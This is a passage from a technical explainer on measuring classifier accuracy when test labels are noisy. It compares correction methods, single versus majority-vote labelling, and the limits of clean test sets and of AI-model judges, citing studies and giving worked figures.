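Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the procedure above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the pool. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.49 when 10% of labels are wrong and 0.84 when 2% are. With a very large pool, these values reduce the number of clean labels needed by factors of 1.6 and 5.2, respectively.

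Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the cheap labels are no more accurate than the classifier, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of clean labels needed by more than half, however many cheap labels there are. In the running example, the labels and the classifier are equally accurate at a 10% error rate, and the 1.6-fold saving is close to the twofold limit. In tests on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the researchers saw larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

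*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that the best spam filters make fewer errors than labels from user feedback contain, even when trained on those labels. When a filter is more accurate than the user reports, they can at most halve the number of clean labels needed to evaluate it, no matter how many reports there are.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the main corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. For three pairs of chatbots, they treated a random 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair, as known and used a language model's verdicts for the rest. They repeated this random division 1,000 times. In some comparisons, the 90% intervals from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. Prediction-powered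 inference with a tuned weight gave intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide that contained the true rate about as often as they should. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide with a weight of 1, and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 100%. The researchers also proved that, in large samples with imperfect verdicts, Rogan–Gladen always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference if both use the same checked examples.

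The next table gives the typical error of each method, including bias, in percentage points for the pool of 1,000. Methods that need checked labels use 100 chosen at random. The figures are approximate and assume that retraining doesn't change the classifier's mistakes.

| Method | 10% wrong, independent | 2% wrong, independent | 10% wrong, learned by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over splits, uncorrected | 8.1 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
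| 100 clean examples alone | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Correction with the exact overall error rate | 1.5 | 1.1 | 21.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, both rates estimated from the 100 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Average difference added in full | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Average difference with the best weight | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Correction with an exactly known error rate is the best method in the first two columns and by far the worst in the third. The tuned average difference is never far from the best, so it is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of errors the pool contains.

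A builder can reduce the typical error by choosing the examples less evenly, but this reintroduces some risk. Suppose the builder checks 50 of the 180 examples where the classifier disagrees with the label and 50 of the other 820, then weights each group by its size in the pool. With independent errors, the typical error falls to 1.9 points. But if the classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes, all the wrong labels are among the 820 agreements, which get only half the checks, and the typical error rises to 4.2 points.

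Other papers adapt these methods. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many clean labels a builder needs to detect an effect of a given size. For pass-or-fail decisions, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates on a small checked set and uses them in a test that limits false positives. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes using cheap labels only where they are informative, which can help when their quality varies across the data.

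### One label each or several

Someone collecting new test labels from fallible people has to decide whether to label many examples once or fewer examples several times. Dorner and Hardt studied this choice for comparing two classifiers on a two-class task. They proved that, with a large enough labeling budget, labeling many examples once is more likely to identify the better classifier than taking majority votes on fewer examples. They conjecture that this is true for any budget, and a search of nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

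Suppose the budget is 600 labels and each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The builder could label 600 examples once, or label 200 examples three times and take the majority vote, which is wrong 2.8% of the time. For the earlier pair of classifiers, with true accuracies of 90% and 87%, the better one scores higher on about 97% of the 600-example test sets and 89% of the 200-example ones. The majority vote increases the expected gap between their scores from 2.4 to 2.8 points, but that doesn't make up for having a third as many examples.

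The theorem assumes that every example is more likely than not to get a correct label, and that labels are at least as accurate where only the better classifier is right as where only the worse one is. It also assumes that voting doesn't improve the labels disproportionately in the better classifier's favour. Dorner and Hardt make exceptions to their advice when these assumptions fail, when unlabeled examples are expensive, and when the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking. Unlabeled examples are often expensive when the pool is fixed. Once each of its 1,000 examples has a label, any more labels are second opinions unless the builder finds new examples.

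The second exception matters most for measuring accuracy. Single labels on 600 examples give a score that is 8 points too low on average, with a typical error of 8.2 points. Taking the majority vote of three labels on each of 200 examples reduces the bias to 2.2 points and the typical error to 3.2, so voting is much better here. But if the builder knows the labellers' error rate and corrects for it, single labels are better, with a typical error of 2.0 points compared with 2.5 for majority votes. A builder therefore can't use the theorem to decide how to measure accuracy, because the better method depends on what the builder knows about the errors.

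Even for rankings, Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels per example on a small sample. Disagreements can reveal unclear instructions or the need for expert labellers, and it is cheaper to fix such problems before collecting the remaining labels.

### Weaknesses of a clean test set

Checking labels is expensive, so clean test sets tend to be small. A set of 100 examples measures the accuracy of a 90% accurate classifier to within about 6 percentage points. If a class makes up 5% of the data, the set contains only about five examples of it. Repeated splits test every example in the pool and show how much the classifier changes with its training data, which a single trained classifier can't show.

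Having an AI model label the test set can save money, but it can also favour the wrong classifiers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt describe a two-class case in which every tested classifier is right wherever the labelling model is right, and on some other examples too. Each additional correct answer then contradicts the model's label, so the better a classifier is, the lower it scores. Classifiers won't follow this pattern exactly on real data, but the researchers also found that labels from Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, gave a badly wrong ranking of the ten best models.

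A clean test set can also differ from the data in use because its examples come from another source or because checking changes the mix of examples. Suppose the experts discard the 10% of examples that they find ambiguous, and the classifier is right on 60% of those and 93.3% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 90% on all the data but 93.3% on the clean set. An average over random splits of the full pool wouldn't have this bias, although any wrong labels would still distort it.

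A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a builder tries 100 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90% and independent mistakes, the best score on 200 clean examples will be around 95%. Choosing the best averaged score from a pool of 1,000 causes the same problem, though the best score is closer to 3 points too high. Classifiers often make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but the ranking of the classifiers changed little. Dorner and Hardt also mention Blum and Hardt's 2015 proposal to guard against this problem by revealing a new score only if it is substantially better than the previous best. A builder can also keep a second clean set for a single final test.

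### Labels that can't be reproduced

Experts or crowd workers may give different answers when they label the same examples again. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, repeated the human checks from the 2021 survey by Northcutt and colleagues for nine of its ten datasets. Five new workers judged each example, and the researchers compared the new majority verdicts with the old ones using Krippendorff's alpha:

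$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1-\text{observed agreement}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the Amazon reviews, the old and new verdicts agreed on 64.8% of examples, but chance alone would give 62.0%, so alpha was only 0.07. Alpha was equally low for the film reviews and newsgroup posts, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of these three text datasets. The six image datasets had values from 0.38 to 0.58, below the 0.6 threshold that researchers often use.

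The workers saw only examples that the survey had flagged, many of which were hard for people as well, so these results don't mean that the original datasets have random labels. The repetition also differed from the original, for instance by leaving out the example pictures that had helped workers recognise some classes. But flagged examples are the kind that a label-cleaning project sends to human checkers. If the checkers' verdicts are this unstable, the project may get a roughly repeatable estimate of how many labels are wrong without establishing which ones.

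Better-qualified workers gave more consistent answers. In a pilot with 100 examples from each dataset, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.64 for the Amazon reviews and from 0.43 to 0.78 for CIFAR-100, and four of the nine datasets exceeded 0.6. Alpha hardly changed for ImageNet, at 0.44. Before relying on a clean test set, a builder can have a second group relabel part of it and report the agreement.

Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, uses "truthing" to mean labelling data as correctly as possible. The labeller may be a person, a sensor, a laboratory test or another classifier, and each is prone to different errors. Su describes a 1994 study of volcanoes on Venus, where nobody could visit the surface to settle disagreements. To test one scientist's labels, the researchers combined the other scientists' labels and treated the result as correct. Accuracy therefore measured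 each scientist's agreement with the others, and errors that all the scientists shared would not have lowered it.

Su's method calculates the probability of each class from all the labels an example has received, rather than treating one label as the truth. It then estimates the classifier's accuracy and gives a range that reflects the remaining uncertainty. This works even if some labels are missing, labellers disagree, or different people labelled different examples. But the user has to supply the labellers' error rates and the frequency of each class, and the estimate can be wrong if those are wrong.

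Su also shows that any combination of labellers provides as much information as some single labeller, so several mediocre ones can match an expert. If two classes are equally common and the labellers err independently, five people who are each right 80% of the time provide about as much information as one expert who is right 96% of the time. Labellers who share a misunderstanding provide much less.

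### Choosing a method

The sizes in this table are rough guides based on the running example. "Learned" errors are wrong labels that the classifier may have learned to reproduce.

| Purpose | Label errors | Pool or supply of examples | Checking or labelling budget | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank clearly different classifiers | Independent, equally common in each class | About 1,000 or more | None | Repeated splits, the same ones for every classifier |
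| Rank two close classifiers | Possibly learned | Any size | About 100 labels | Check the labels where the classifiers disagree |
| Build a new two-class test set for ranking | Independent | Plenty of unlabeled examples | A fixed number of new labels | One label each on as many examples as possible |
| Measure accuracy | 1% or fewer | About 1,000 | None | Repeated splits, with a note of the possible bias |
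| Measure accuracy | Independent, at a reliably known rate | Several hundred or more | None | Repeated splits, corrected for the known rate |
| Measure accuracy | Possibly learned, at a known rate | Any size | None | A range from $O-e$ to $O+e$ |
| Measure accuracy | Unknown pattern, but fewer errors than the classifier makes | Several times the number of checks | 100 random checks or more | Repeated splits plus the average difference, with a tuned weight |
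| Measure accuracy | At least as many errors as the classifier makes | Any size | Several hundred checks | A clean test set, since the pool can at most halve the checks needed |
| Measure accuracy on data from a new source | Any | Any size | Several hundred new examples | A clean test set from the new source |
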